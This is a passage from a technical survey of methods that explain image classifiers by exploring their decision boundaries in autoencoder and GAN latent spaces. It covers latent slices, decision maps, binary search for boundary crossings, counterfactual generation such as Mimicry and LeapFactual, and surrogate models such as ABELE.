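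The Fashion-MNIST example is a sandal that the classifier labelled as an ankle boot. The generated images change smoothly from sandal to boot, and Zeng and colleagues marked areas that, when blank in a boot-shaped image, seem to go with the label "ankle boot". They point out that someone who doesn't know that some sandals are shaped like boots would find the error hard to understand. This example is more informative than the digit one because an engineer can learn from it which kind of product is missing from the training data or too rare in it. The digit example mainly suggests that the classifier uses a sensible feature, since most people would say that an open top distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

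Zeng and colleagues also noticed that, among images with the same label, those near the boundary had "higher fidelity", and related this to classifiers' tendency to make errors there. A simpler explanation is that the misread digit probably lay close to the boundary, so the images near the boundary were also the ones whose codes had moved least from $z_0$. The team had no measure of fidelity with which to tell these explanations apart.

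They ran no test with users, so all these readings are their own. Each reading is a hypothesis, often one that is easy to check. If the open top matters, for example, someone could widen the gap in the original 4 with an image editor and run the classifier once more to see whether that particular edit corrects the label.

### How literal the picture is

Zeng and colleagues call their display a "verbatim" manifestation of the decision boundary, because the actual classifier labels every image in it. They contrast this with LIME's approximation.

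The claim holds for the labels. If the display shows a generated digit in orange, the classifier labels that image 9, whereas a surrogate could give it a different label. The claim doesn't hold for the whole boundary, because the display shows only the boundary of $g(z) = f(D(z))$.

Even the boundary of $g$ is visible only through samples. If two adjacent images have different labels, the boundary lies somewhere between them, but matching labels don't rule out a boundary there. Suppose that along one axis the classifier assigns the label 9 to positions between 1.2 and 1.8 and the label 4 everywhere else. With a step length of 1, the images at 0, 1 and 2 are all labelled 4 and drawn in purple, so the viewer sees no boundary. Halving the step adds an image at 1.5, which is labelled 9 and reveals the strip.

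Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction loses some detail and that they haven't measured how much. They suggest measuring the loss with the mean absolute error between pixels or a similar score, but two images can be close by such a score and still get different labels.

In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) present LAPEX, an interactive program they built for exploring a classifier through a β-VAE. They warn users not to take its displays as a literal depiction of decision boundaries, and recommend using it to form hypotheses about the classifier. What Zeng and colleagues did with their 4 and their sandal is also better described as forming hypotheses.

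### Grids and triangles

LAPEX starts from the whole dataset instead of a single input. Its base view is a scatter plot of the training data's latent codes, where each dot can be coloured by its true label, $f(x)$ or $f(D(E(x)))$. Vanbrabant and colleagues used a two-dimensional latent space for MNIST, so the plot shows all of it. For Fashion-MNIST they used 16 dimensions and had to choose a plane to plot.

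Their default is the plane in which the codes vary most. A principal component analysis (PCA) gives the mean code $\bar z$ and two perpendicular directions of greatest variance, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The program lays a grid over the plot, from $-N$ to $N$ both ways, and turns each grid point $(p, q)$ back into a latent code:

$$z = \bar z + p\,v_1 + q\,v_2.$$

The program uses inverse PCA to map each cell of the plot to a latent code. It decodes the code into an image, passes the image to the classifier and colours the cell by the label. If the classifier returns scores as well as labels, the colour is stronger where confidence is higher. A user can also select two cells and move a slider along the straight line between their codes. The program decodes and labels points on this line, so the user can see one class turn into another and where the label changes.

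The coloured zones of the grid look much tidier than the scatter plot, where dots of different classes overlap. Vanbrabant and colleagues count this as an advantage, since each point of the latent space decodes to only one image, but the grid leaves out information that the overlap showed. Many different 16-dimensional codes land on the same spot of the plot, and the grid shows only the one that lies in the plane. If the codes follow the prior in all 16 dimensions, a typical example lies $\sqrt{14}$ (about 3.7) from the plane, nearly its whole distance from the mean code. A dot may then sit on a cell whose image looks nothing like the example the dot represents. The gap is smaller if a high $\beta$ has left some dimensions unused.

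Another weakness of PCA is that the plane of greatest variance becomes more arbitrary as the codes match the prior more closely, because the prior has the same variance in every direction. The choice of plane also doesn't depend on the classifier.

The second display stays closer to real examples. Vanbrabant and colleagues select anchor points, including prototypes, which are typical of their class, and "criticisms", which are atypical. A Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of joining scattered points into a mesh without unnecessarily thin triangles, connects the anchors on the plot. For each triangle, the program averages the codes of the three corners, decodes the average and fills the whole triangle with the colour of its label. It can also show other mixtures of the corners,

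$$z = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + w_3 z_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1,$$

with no negative weights. When two of the weights are positive and the third is zero, the image lies on an edge and forms a bridge between two real examples.

Since the corners are full 16-dimensional codes, each triangle can tilt in its own direction. Together the triangles form a faceted surface that passes through the anchors, which the flat grid may miss by a wide margin. The drawing is coarse, however, because each triangle has only one label. The coloured border has to follow the edges of the mesh, so it shows little about where the boundary actually runs.

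Interpolating between known examples is not guaranteed to give points in a relevant part of the data distribution, because the straight line between two codes can cross a region without any training codes. Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of limitations, but contradict it elsewhere by writing that such points are guaranteed to lie in a relevant part of the distribution.

After participants in a user study asked for views of just two classes, Vanbrabant and colleagues added a different way to choose the plane. It uses structural similarity, or SSIM, a score that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The program draws 32 random codes $z_i$ from the selected classes and computes, for each latent axis $j$,

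$$S_j = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} \mathrm{SSIM}\bigl(D(z_i + 3e_j),\; D(z_i - 3e_j)\bigr).$$

The display uses the two axes with the lowest $S_j$, which change the images most. In the published example, the two selected classes filled most of the grid, but nobody has tested these local views with users.

This rule also does not take the classifier into account. An axis that turns a white shirt black may have a very low $S_j$ and no effect on the label. The program could instead rank the axes by how often the two ends, $z_i + 3e_j$ and $z_i - 3e_j$, get different labels. With 16 axes, it already decodes 1,024 images to compute the scores, so this change would add only 1,024 queries to $f$.

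### What a plane leaves out

Grids and matrices are latent slices, flat cuts through a space with more dimensions. How much of the boundary they miss depends on the angle of the cut. As before, take a boundary that is flat near $z_0$, at distance $m$, with a unit vector $n$ pointing straight at it. In a plane through $z_0$ this boundary appears as a line at distance

$$d = \frac{m}{\lVert n_P\rVert},$$

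where $n_P$ is the part of $n$ that lies in the plane. The length $\lVert n_P\rVert$ is the cosine of the angle between $n$ and the plane. If the plane contains $n$, the line appears at its true distance. If $n$ is perpendicular to the plane, the line never appears.

For a random plane, the average of $\lVert n_P\rVert^2$ is $2/k$, because the squared components of $n$ along $k$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages $1/k$, and the plane contains two of those axes. The typical apparent distance is therefore $m\sqrt{k/2}$, which is about 4.5 when $k = 10$ and $m = 2$. The corners of a grid that spans $\pm 3$ along both axes are only 4.2 from its centre, so the typical line falls outside the grid.

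Some planes do better than the typical one. For a random plane, the probability that $\lVert n_P\rVert^2$ exceeds $c$ is $(1-c)^{(k-2)/2}$, and averaging over the direction of the line gives the share of planes on which it crosses the grid. With $m = 2$ the results are:

| Latent dimensions $k$ | Typical apparent distance | Share of random planes on which a $\pm 3$ grid shows the boundary |
|---|---|---|
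| 2 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 61% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 28% |
| 16 | 5.7 | 11% |
| 20 | 6.3 | 6% |

So most random slices through a ten-dimensional latent space would have a single colour, even though a step of length 2 in the right direction changes the label. A viewer could easily take the uniform colour as a sign that the classifier's answer is stable. A wider grid would include the decision boundary more often, but its outer cells would show samples decoded from codes far from the training data.

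In practice the user chooses the slice, and a good choice can considerably improve the odds of finding the boundary. Suppose $n$ has components 0.7 and 0.5 along two of the ten axes. On single-axis paths the boundary appears at $2/0.7 = 2.9$ and $2/0.5 = 4$. In a matrix of the two axes together it appears at $2/\sqrt{0.74} = 2.3$, close to its true distance of 2. Zeng and colleagues propose using the paths to find such axes and then combining them, which is therefore much better than picking a plane at random. This helps less when $n$ is spread evenly over all ten axes, because every pair then gives the typical distance of 4.5.

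The plane through the codes of $x$, $a$ and $b$ from the corrected algorithm is a more reliable choice. It contains the entire morph, including the change of label between $a$ and $x$, and shows how the boundary continues on both sides of the path.

Slices can mislead about shape as well as distance. Suppose a classifier labels points in a ring-shaped region of a three-dimensional latent space as 9 and all other points as 4. A flat cut across the ring through its centre shows two separate islands of 9s, although the rest of the ring connects them outside the cut. A viewer would naturally look for two kinds of 9. A parallel cut that misses the ring shows no 9s.

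### Surfaces in data space

Researchers in data visualisation have worked on the same problem, but they usually start with a projection $P$, such as t-SNE, which places the training examples on a plane. They then build an inverse projection $P^{-1}$, which produces an example for any point on the plane. Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea, in *Image-based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries* (2018), used this to fill the gaps in scatter plots. They applied the inverse projection to every pixel and coloured the pixel by the class the classifier assigns to the resulting example. The resulting picture is called a decision map. When an autoencoder has two latent dimensions, its decoder serves as the inverse projection, so LAPEX's grid for MNIST is a decision map.

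Rodrigues and colleagues take several samples per pixel. The hue shows the most common label, and the saturation depends on the share of samples that have it:

$$c = \frac{\text{number of samples with the most common label}}{\text{number of samples in the pixel}}.$$

If nine of a pixel's fifteen samples get one label and six get another, $c$ is 0.6 and the pixel turns greyish. The value $c$ is called the "confusion", though a high value means agreement. The pixel's brightness shows how many samples it contains.

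One study compared three classifiers on 2,310 samples of outdoor images, each described by 19 features and belonging to one of seven classes. The scatter plots looked nearly the same for all three, but the maps showed that the most accurate classifier (95%, against 87% and 89%) gave one class a visibly larger zone in two places. All three maps used the same projection, so the differences came from the classifiers. Comparing classifiers on one fixed slice is a good use of such pictures, because the slice leaves out the same parts of the space for every classifier.

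*Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) examines how much a decision map omits. Wang and Telea began with a dataset they could check by eye, 100 iris flowers of two species, each described by three measurements. They trained six classifiers and computed the true boundary of each on a 150 × 150 × 150 grid. They then plotted all the points from three mapping methods in the same three-dimensional space. Every map was a curved sheet that passed among the data points and cut the true boundary roughly at right angles, so the line on the map shows only where the sheet and the boundary intersect. One classifier, a decision tree, had a class with two disconnected zones, and only one of the three maps showed both.

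Wang and Telea could not view the sheet directly in more than three dimensions, so they estimated its dimension. Around each generated point, they took the 120 nearest generated points and counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to account for 95% of the variation. Two of the methods, DBM and SDBM, gave exactly 2 almost everywhere, for datasets with between 10 and 784 dimensions. The third, DeepView, averaged 2.2, with values up to 9 near the training examples. When Wang and Telea magnified the areas with high values, these also fell to about 2, so the sheet is crumpled there but still two-dimensional. The MNIST images themselves scored about 53. That is probably too high, since other estimates lie between 13 and 33, but even those are far above 2.

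This result could be expected, since any smooth function of two coordinates produces a surface. Wang and Telea reply that a mapping from the plane need not be smooth, and that space-filling curves show how a line can cover a whole square. But a decision map built that way would be undesirable, because neighbouring pixels could show completely different images. The study's account of where the sheets lie is more useful. The sheets of DBM and SDBM are smooth and stay at some distance from many training examples, while DeepView's bends sharply to connect them. None of the methods is designed to direct its sheet towards the decision boundary. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, had already found that none of the three was best on every measure.

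### Choosing a better surface, or moving it

If a map can show only one surface, it makes sense to choose one on which the classes are easy to tell apart. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) arrange the examples by how the classifier treats them. For each pixel of an image, they compute a Shapley value, which is the pixel's contribution to the classifier's output, averaged over many combinations of the other pixels. They project each image's list of Shapley values onto the plane instead of the image itself, then train an inverse projection from the plane back to images.

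They judge the result by map accuracy, the share of real examples that lie on a pixel whose label matches the one the classifier gives them. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, map accuracy rose from 25.3% with the ordinary map to 85.4% with theirs. The classifier was 95.3% accurate, so the many small islands in the ordinary map were a fault of the map, though a viewer would have blamed the classifier. On the other datasets map accuracy fell, from 96.8% to 91.8% on MNIST and from 49.4% to 44.4% on CIFAR-4, which contains colour photographs of aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships.

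The SVHN map led to a real discovery about the classifier. It contained several zones each for the digits 3 and 7, and the examples in them showed that the classifier separates light digits on a dark background from dark digits on a light one. But the images that the CIFAR-4 map generates don't resemble the originals, whether or not it uses Shapley values. Watkin and colleagues argue that poor reconstructions aren't a problem, because they let the map sample regions further from the data. This is hard to accept for a picture meant to explain individual decisions, since a viewer can't learn much from the label of an unrecognisable image. The method is also slow, taking about 21 hours for SVHN, although a sample of 10,000 images gave an equally accurate map in three hours. Their way of estimating Shapley values also needs access to the network, not just to the labels it outputs.

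Map accuracy would also be useful for latent slices. In LAPEX, for instance, one could count the dots that match the colour of the grid cell beneath them. A low count would indicate that the plane does not reliably show how the classifier labels real examples.

The alternative is to let the user move the surface. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to record in 16 numbers, $r$, what the projection loses about each example. A decoder then reconstructs the example from $r$ and its position $p$ on the plane. A third network learns to predict $p$ from $r$ while the encoder learns to prevent this, so that $r$ holds only information that the position lacks. For MNIST arranged by t-SNE, the position mostly determines which digit appears, and $r$ determines the handwriting style.

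For positions between the training examples, the method interpolates $r$, which gives an ordinary surface. The user can then choose a source position $p_s$ and a target example $t$, and pull the surface towards the target:

$$x(p) = D\Bigl(p,\; r_p + \alpha\, e^{-\lVert p - p_s\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,(r_t - r_{p_s})\Bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull, and $\sigma$ sets how far from the source it extends. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing moves, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the surface away from the target. As the user changes $\alpha$, the surface sweeps through the data space. When Wang and colleagues pooled the images from 50 settings of $\alpha$ with a single target, the estimated dimension rose from about 2 to about 3. They showed the effect on decision maps only for artificial data with three dimensions and six clusters. For digits, clothes and animal faces, they studied the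 generated images but not a classifier's boundary.

A VAE with ten latent dimensions allows the same kind of movement without any extra training. A slice uses two directions, and the other eight can each have a slider. The difficulty is choosing the settings, since five positions on each of eight sliders give $5^8 = 390{,}625$ different slices. Shifting the plane by a distance $h$ along a unit vector $w$ perpendicular to it changes the apparent distance of the boundary to

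$$d = \frac{m - h\,(n \cdot w)}{\lVert n_P\rVert}.$$

In the ten-dimensional example with $m = 2$ and an apparent distance of 4.5, a shift of 1.5 in the best direction brings the line to within 1.5 units of the centre, well inside the grid. The same shift in a typical random direction brings the line only to about 3.4, or moves it out to 5.5 if the shift points the wrong way. A real example from the other class is a good guide to the best direction, because its code usually lies on the far side of the boundary.

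## Finding the crossing point between two classes

A grid locates the boundary only to within the spacing of its samples. If two codes decode to images that the classifier labels differently, a search along the path between them can locate a boundary point far more precisely with a few queries. The morph from the previous section usually provides such a pair, with a correctly labelled 4 and the 4 that the classifier misread as a 9.

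### Halving the path

Suppose $f$ labels $D(z_a)$ "sandal" and $D(z_b)$ "ankle boot". A binary search then works as follows:

1. Decode the midpoint $(z_a + z_b)/2$ and ask $f$ for its label.
2. If the label is "sandal", replace $z_a$ with the midpoint. Otherwise, replace $z_b$.
3. Repeat until the two codes are close enough.

Each query halves the interval that contains the crossing. On a path of length 6, ten queries narrow that interval to $6/2^{10}$, or about 0.006, while ten evenly spaced samples are about 0.6 apart. Evenly spaced sampling would need about 1,000 queries to reach the same precision.

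The search assumes that the classifier gives different labels to the two decoded images, not just to the originals. The two current endpoints then always have different labels, so there is always a crossing between them. With more than two classes, the search may find a crossing from "sandal" to a third class, such as "sneaker".

Halving finds only one crossing, and not necessarily the nearest. Suppose the path runs from a sandal at position 0 to an ankle boot at position 6, and $f$ gives the label "ankle boot" between 1 and 2, "sandal" from 2 to 4.4, and "ankle boot" from there to the end. The first midpoint, at 3, is labelled "sandal", so the search discards everything before it and ends at 4.4. A viewer would think the boundary was more than four times as far along this path as it is. Ten evenly spaced samples would reveal all three crossings, and seven halvings at each would then locate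 them to within 0.005, for 31 queries in total. Sampling before halving is a better default, although it can still miss a strip narrower than 0.6.

The image at the crossing shows whether the classifier's boundary matches a person's judgement. If it looks halfway between a sandal and a boot, the boundary is roughly where a person would put it. If it is plainly a sandal, the classifier switches to boot too early. Comparing the images on either side of the crossing doesn't explain why the label changes, because their codes are 0.006 apart and they look the same.

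### Borderline examples from two autoencoders

DeepDIG, which Karimi and colleagues introduced in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, was an early combination of autoencoders and binary search. It trains an autoencoder $A_1$ to turn images of one class, $s$, into near-copies that the classifier assigns to another class, $t$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{x} \lVert x - A_1(x)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(A_1(x)),\,t\bigr),$$

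where the cross-entropy CE measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from certainty about $t$. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.8$. A second autoencoder, $A_2$, turns these copies into further copies that the classifier assigns to $s$ again. The two copies lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepDIG then halves the straight line between them, averaging pixels instead of codes, until the probabilities of $s$ and $t$ differ by less than 0.0001. If a midpoint gets a third label, the search stops and reports a failure.

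Karimi and colleagues compared DeepDIG with a baseline that halves the line between random pairs of training images. For 1s and 2s from MNIST, DeepDIG succeeded on about 99% of pairs with each of two classifiers, while the baseline succeeded on 79% with one and 48% with the other. For cars and birds from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, DeepDIG succeeded on 71% and 74% of pairs, and the baseline on 12% and 14%. A good reason to halve latent paths instead of pixel paths is that the average of two unrelated photographs looks like a double exposure, which a classifier may well assign to a third class.

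DeepDIG's borderline images look realistic mainly because they are near-copies of real ones. For example, an image on the border between 1 and 2 still looks like an ordinary 1 if it began as a 1. Such an image shows that the boundary runs close to real digits, but not what turns a 1 into a 2. The method also needs the classifier's derivatives for training, and two new autoencoders for each direction between each pair of classes, which makes 180 autoencoders for ten classes.

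In the same study, Karimi and colleagues measured how often the label changes along straight lines between borderline examples. They sampled points along each line and divided the number of label changes by the number of samples. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, scored about 0.036, twice as much as simpler networks. A score of 0.036 would mean three or four label changes over 100 samples. Lines that start and end at the boundary probably cross it more often than most, but assuming a single crossing is still risky.

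### Following the gradient

With access to the classifier's derivatives, a search can start from one input and needs no example on the other side. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, start at $z = E(x)$ and take small steps that reduce

$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(x, D(z)\bigr) + \lambda\,\ell\bigl(f(D(z)), y'\bigr).$$

The left-hand term measures the change to the input, $\ell$ measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search stops when the label switches to $y'$. (The printed algorithm adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would increase the loss.)

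In one of Joshi and colleagues' MNIST examples, the search crossed more than one boundary. As it moved a 5 towards 7, the classifier's label changed first to 8 and only later to 7, although the images between those two changes already looked like 7s to the researchers. If we saw only the last crossing, we would miss this error.

They also used the method to look for bias in classifiers that label hair as black or blond. One classifier was trained on all the black-haired and blond faces in a collection of celebrity photographs, and the other only on black-haired men and blond women. They moved each face across the hair-colour boundary and used a separate classifier to check whether the face's apparent gender had changed. It changed for 17% of faces with the first classifier and 43% with the second. For blond women, the figures were 5% and 50%.

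The comparison is convincing because both classifiers used the same generator. The 17% alone would be hard to interpret, because if blond men are rare in the generator's training data, a step towards blond hair may also make a face look more feminine, even if the classifier uses only hair.

In *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) used a similar search, which they called REVISE, to produce counterfactual explanations for people whom a model expected to default on credit. For one client, it suggested a highest bill of 1,549 over the past six months and a most recent bill of 2,060. Joshi and colleagues point out that these values contradict each other, so staying within the decoder's outputs evidently doesn't guarantee a possible record.

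*A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (2020) replaces the gradient with an evolutionary search that needs no derivatives, because it tries variations and keeps the best. The paper reports that this search converges faster than gradient descent with momentum and produces examples that are at least as realistic.

### Mixing codes layer by layer

Mimicry, a program by Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, also uses an evolutionary search, but it looks for images that leave the classifier evenly torn between two classes. Its generator belongs to the StyleGAN family. Such a generator first turns its random input into an intermediate code $w$, which has a separate part for each layer of the network. In StyleGAN2 the early layers mostly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture and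 the last ones colour. Weißl and colleagues use versions that also take a class label, so they can generate an example of any class. The search has five steps:

1. Generate an image of the chosen class from a code $w_0$. If the classifier mislabels it, draw another.
2. Find the class with the second-highest probability, the runner-up, and generate a code $w_g$ for that class.
3. Mix the two codes: $w' = \kappa w_0 + (1-\kappa)w_g$, with a separate weight $\kappa$ for each layer.
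4. Generate an image from $w'$, query the classifier and score the result.
5. Let an evolutionary optimiser, AGE-MOEA-2, propose new weights based on the best ones so far, and return to step 3.

With the same $\kappa$ for every layer, $w'$ would move along the straight line from $w_g$ to $w_0$. Separate weights let the search change, for example, an object's shape while keeping its colours.

The optimiser minimises two quantities. One penalises weights that resemble earlier ones, to keep the search from settling too soon. The other measures the imbalance between the classifier's probabilities for the original class, $p_0$, and the runner-up, $p_r$:

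$$\frac{|p_0 - p_r|}{p_0 + p_r}.$$

The difference between the two classes' probabilities is 0 when they are equal, even if both are 0.2 and a third class has 0.6, so a difference of 0 doesn't guarantee that the image is on the decision boundary.

Choosing the runner-up as the target is sensible but doesn't always lead to the nearest boundary. If the scores are linear near the input, the distance to a tie with class $j$ is

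$$\frac{s_1 - s_j}{\lVert \nabla s_1 - \nabla s_j\rVert}.$$

Suppose the runner-up trails by 1 and its denominator is 0.5, while the third-placed class trails by 2 and its denominator is 4. The runner-up's boundary is then 2 units away, while the third-placed class's boundary is 0.5 units away. Mimicry can partly correct for this because it allows the target to change during the search.

#### The comparison with DeepJanus and Sinvad

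Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with two earlier programs, DeepJanus and Sinvad. DeepJanus represents an image by the control points of its outlines and moves those points. It was introduced in *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), which defines the "frontier of behaviours" as the inputs at which a system starts to misbehave. Sinvad adds noise to VAE codes and recombines them. The test covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the house numbers of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. DeepJanus can't represent the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images. Each program searched for ten borderline images per class, with at most 15,000 queries for each.

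Mimicry came closest to the boundary on all five datasets, by up to 25 times according to the published abstract. Its advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with Sinvad on MNIST ($p = 0.283$). "Closeness" here is the distance between the classifier's probabilities and a perfect tie, with 0.5 for each of two classes and 0 for the rest. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 are at distance 0.014, and 0.9 and 0.1 are at distance 0.57. The measure doesn't capture how much an image would have to change to cross the boundary. If the classifier is steep, a tiny change to the image could move its probabilities from one of these pairs to the other.

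Mimicry also stayed on the intended boundary more often. On ImageNet, the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two for 7% of Mimicry's images and 59% of Sinvad's. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0% and 30%.

About 20 people per dataset then looked at ten images from each program and selected every class they could recognise. Validity is the share of answers that named any class in the dataset, and label preservation the share that named the original one:

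| Dataset | Validity: Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus | Label preservation: Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 46.0% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.4% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 41.7% | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| SVHN | 86.5% | 67.3% | 79.0% | 24.0% | 13.4% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 58.9% | – | 47.0% | 25.5% | – |
| ImageNet | 71.1% | 70.7% | – | 18.8% | 24.3% | – |

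The abstract's "up to 36% higher validity rate" corresponds to CIFAR-10, where the difference is 21 percentage points. The ImageNet difference is far too small to be meaningful with only ten images per program.

High label preservation isn't necessarily desirable in a borderline image. People shown Mimicry's MNIST images named the original digit in 46% of answers and the runner-up in 42%, so they were about as divided as the classifier. That makes these images better for showing what lies between two classes. For DeepJanus, the split was 69% to 9%. Its images are better evidence of mistakes, because most people still saw the original digit when the classifier was undecided.

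On ImageNet, 71% of answers about Mimicry's images named some class, but only 25% named the original class or the runner-up, so at least 46% named only other classes. Some of these answers may reflect ordinary confusion between similar classes, since the ten classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray. Weißl and colleagues suggest that mixing two classes can also produce objects nobody recognises.

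Sinvad did poorly partly because its stopping rule ended the search at the earliest opportunity on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The experiment also leaves out the simplest alternative, a binary search along the straight path from $w_0$ to $w_g$, which would take a few dozen queries at most. We therefore can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the layer-by-layer search and how much from a better generator. Mimicry took about 80 seconds per 15,000 queries on the four sets of small images and nearly seven minutes on ImageNet, while Sinvad took 3 to 8 seconds.

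Mimicry generates its own starting images, so explaining a particular input would first require finding its latent code, as with other GANs. It also requires probabilities from the classifier, not just labels.

### Going past the learned boundary

A search that stops when the label changes ends just past the classifier's learned boundary, which may differ from the true boundary, where the actual class changes. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *LeapFactual* that an image at the learned boundary may get the label 6 without having the features of a real 6. Such an image is useful for studying the classifier, but someone who wants to see a typical 6 in the same handwriting has to continue past the learned boundary.

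LeapFactual does this with flow matching, a way of training a network to move points from one distribution to another. Each training step takes the latent code $z_1$ of an example that the classifier labelled $c$, a random point $z_0$ from a standard normal distribution and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. The network $v$ learns to predict the direction from $z_0$ to $z_1$ by minimising

$$\bigl\lVert v(t, z_t, c) - (z_1 - z_0)\bigr\rVert^2, \qquad z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1.$$

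After training, following $v$ from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ turns random noise into a code of class $c$, and following it backwards turns a code into noise. LeapFactual first follows $v$ backwards with the input's current label, which removes its class information, then forwards with the target label. Cao and colleagues call these steps lifting and landing.

In one latent dimension, let the codes of sandals have mean $-2$ and those of boots have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Lifting moves a sandal at $-1.4$ to 0.6, and landing moves it to 2.6. The code is now 0.6 above the boot mean, just as it was 0.6 above the sandal mean. This relative position represents features that the two classes share, such as style.

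A full leap of this kind jumps over the boundary. To find the crossing, LeapFactual multiplies $v$ by a small step size, such as 0.1, and repeats the leap. In the example, each small leap moves the code by about 0.3, so if the classifier's boundary is at 0, the fifth leap crosses it. From then on the current label equals the target label, so lifting and landing cancel out and the code stops moving.

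To continue, the method makes the landing step larger than the lifting step, which Cao and colleagues call injection. With step sizes of 0 for lifting and 0.1 for landing, five more leaps move the code from about 0.2 to 1.0, well into the boot region.

On a version of MNIST with measurable stroke properties, the classifier gave the target label to 83% of the images from a gradient search and 99% of those from LeapFactual, with or without injection. It did so for 94% of the images made by switching the class label in a generator that takes the label as an extra input. Without injection, LeapFactual also changed the digits' area, length and slant less than either of the other two methods.

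Cao and colleagues tested the distinction between the two boundaries on galaxy photographs. They trained a weak classifier on a fifth of the data (81% accuracy) and a strong one on all of it (85%), then moved images across the weak classifier's boundary. The weak classifier gave 98% of them the target label, but the strong one gave that label to only 47%. After 25 injection leaps, the strong classifier's figure rose to 82%. The leaps also changed the images more, lowering their structural similarity to the input from 0.86 to 0.74.

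Two classifiers with boundaries in roughly the same place should disagree about many of the images close to them, so the 47% is less worrying than it looks. The strong classifier is also an imperfect reference, since it misclassifies 15% of real galaxies.

Retraining the weak classifier gave more direct evidence. Adding the images from just past the crossing to its training data, with their target labels, lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%. Adding the injected images instead raised it to 82.4%, about a third of the way to the strong classifier's accuracy. An image at the learned boundary is therefore a poor example of its new class, even when it accurately shows where the classifier's label changes.

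LeapFactual needs only labels from the classifier. To demonstrate this, Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, as a stand-in for a person who sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. Five leaps changed the label of 71% of the faces, and twenty changed 99%. But the flow network learns from the classifier's labels, so each new classifier needs a new flow network. Training took 80 seconds for digits and about 22 hours for faces.

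## Fitting a simple model to the labelled neighbours

A binary search finds one crossing point precisely, but it doesn't show which features matter in the rest of the neighbourhood. Looking at the generated neighbours doesn't show this either when there are hundreds of them varying in ten dimensions. Many methods therefore fit a surrogate, a simple model such as a decision tree or a linear formula, to the neighbours and their labels, and base the explanation on the surrogate.

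### What a surrogate gains and loses

A surrogate can use all the latent dimensions at once, so it doesn't depend on finding a good slice. If the boundary is nearly flat and enough neighbours lie on each side of it, a linear surrogate recovers the direction $n$ that leads straight to the boundary. This works even when $n$ is spread evenly over ten axes, where a matrix that varies any two of them may miss the boundary.

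In return, the surrogate has to have roughly the right shape. A decision tree compares one latent coordinate with a threshold at each step. Suppose a flat boundary runs through the centre of a Gaussian cloud, and $n$ has equal components along all $k$ axes. A single threshold then reproduces the classifier's label for a share

$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

of the neighbours. That is 75% in two dimensions, 67% in four and 60% in ten, where guessing would get 50%. A larger tree does better by approximating the diagonal with a staircase, but its long lists of conditions are hard to read. A linear surrogate gets this boundary exactly right. It fails on other shapes, though. If the classifier assigns the label 9 only where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both positive, a tree needs just two thresholds, while the best diagonal line mislabels 12.5% of the cloud.

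Zeng and colleagues reject surrogates. They think methods such as LIME assume that people can't understand complex networks and can only follow simple models. They argue that people recognise patterns well when given a manageable number of examples, and that a user needs to understand only the decision at hand. They also expect that whatever works well in a classifier can most likely be explained, because it reflects real regularities. This last point is optimistic, since a classifier may rely on thousands of real but faint regularities that nobody can put into words.

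The appeal to human pattern recognition is stronger, but someone who looks at the coloured digits and concludes that an open top makes a 4 has also fitted a simple model, informally. If the rule is written down, a program can count the neighbours that the rule gets wrong. The main advantage of showing the neighbours is that a person can see whether they are well formed. A surrogate can be fitted to malformed digits as easily as to normal ones, and a user who sees only the surrogate can't tell the difference.

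### How ABELE works

ABELE does some of both, because it fits a decision tree and then uses the tree to choose images to show. Guidotti and colleagues built it from LORE, their earlier method for tables of data. It works as follows:

1. Train an adversarial autoencoder and encode the input: $z_0 = E(x)$. The latent space has 4 dimensions for MNIST, 8 for Fashion-MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10.
2. Run a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates so far, to find codes close to $z_0$. Some of them should get the same label as $x$, and the others a different one.
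3. Discard every code to which the autoencoder's discriminator gives a score below 0.5. Decode the rest and query $f$ for their labels.
4. Train a decision tree $T$ to predict these labels from the codes.
5. Follow the path that $z_0$ takes through the tree. The conditions along it form the rule for the label of $x$. Then find the paths to other labels that break the fewest of these conditions, which give the counter-rules.
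6. Draw new random codes, keep those that satisfy the rule and pass the discriminator, and decode them into "exemplars". Do the same with the counter-rules to get "counter-exemplars".
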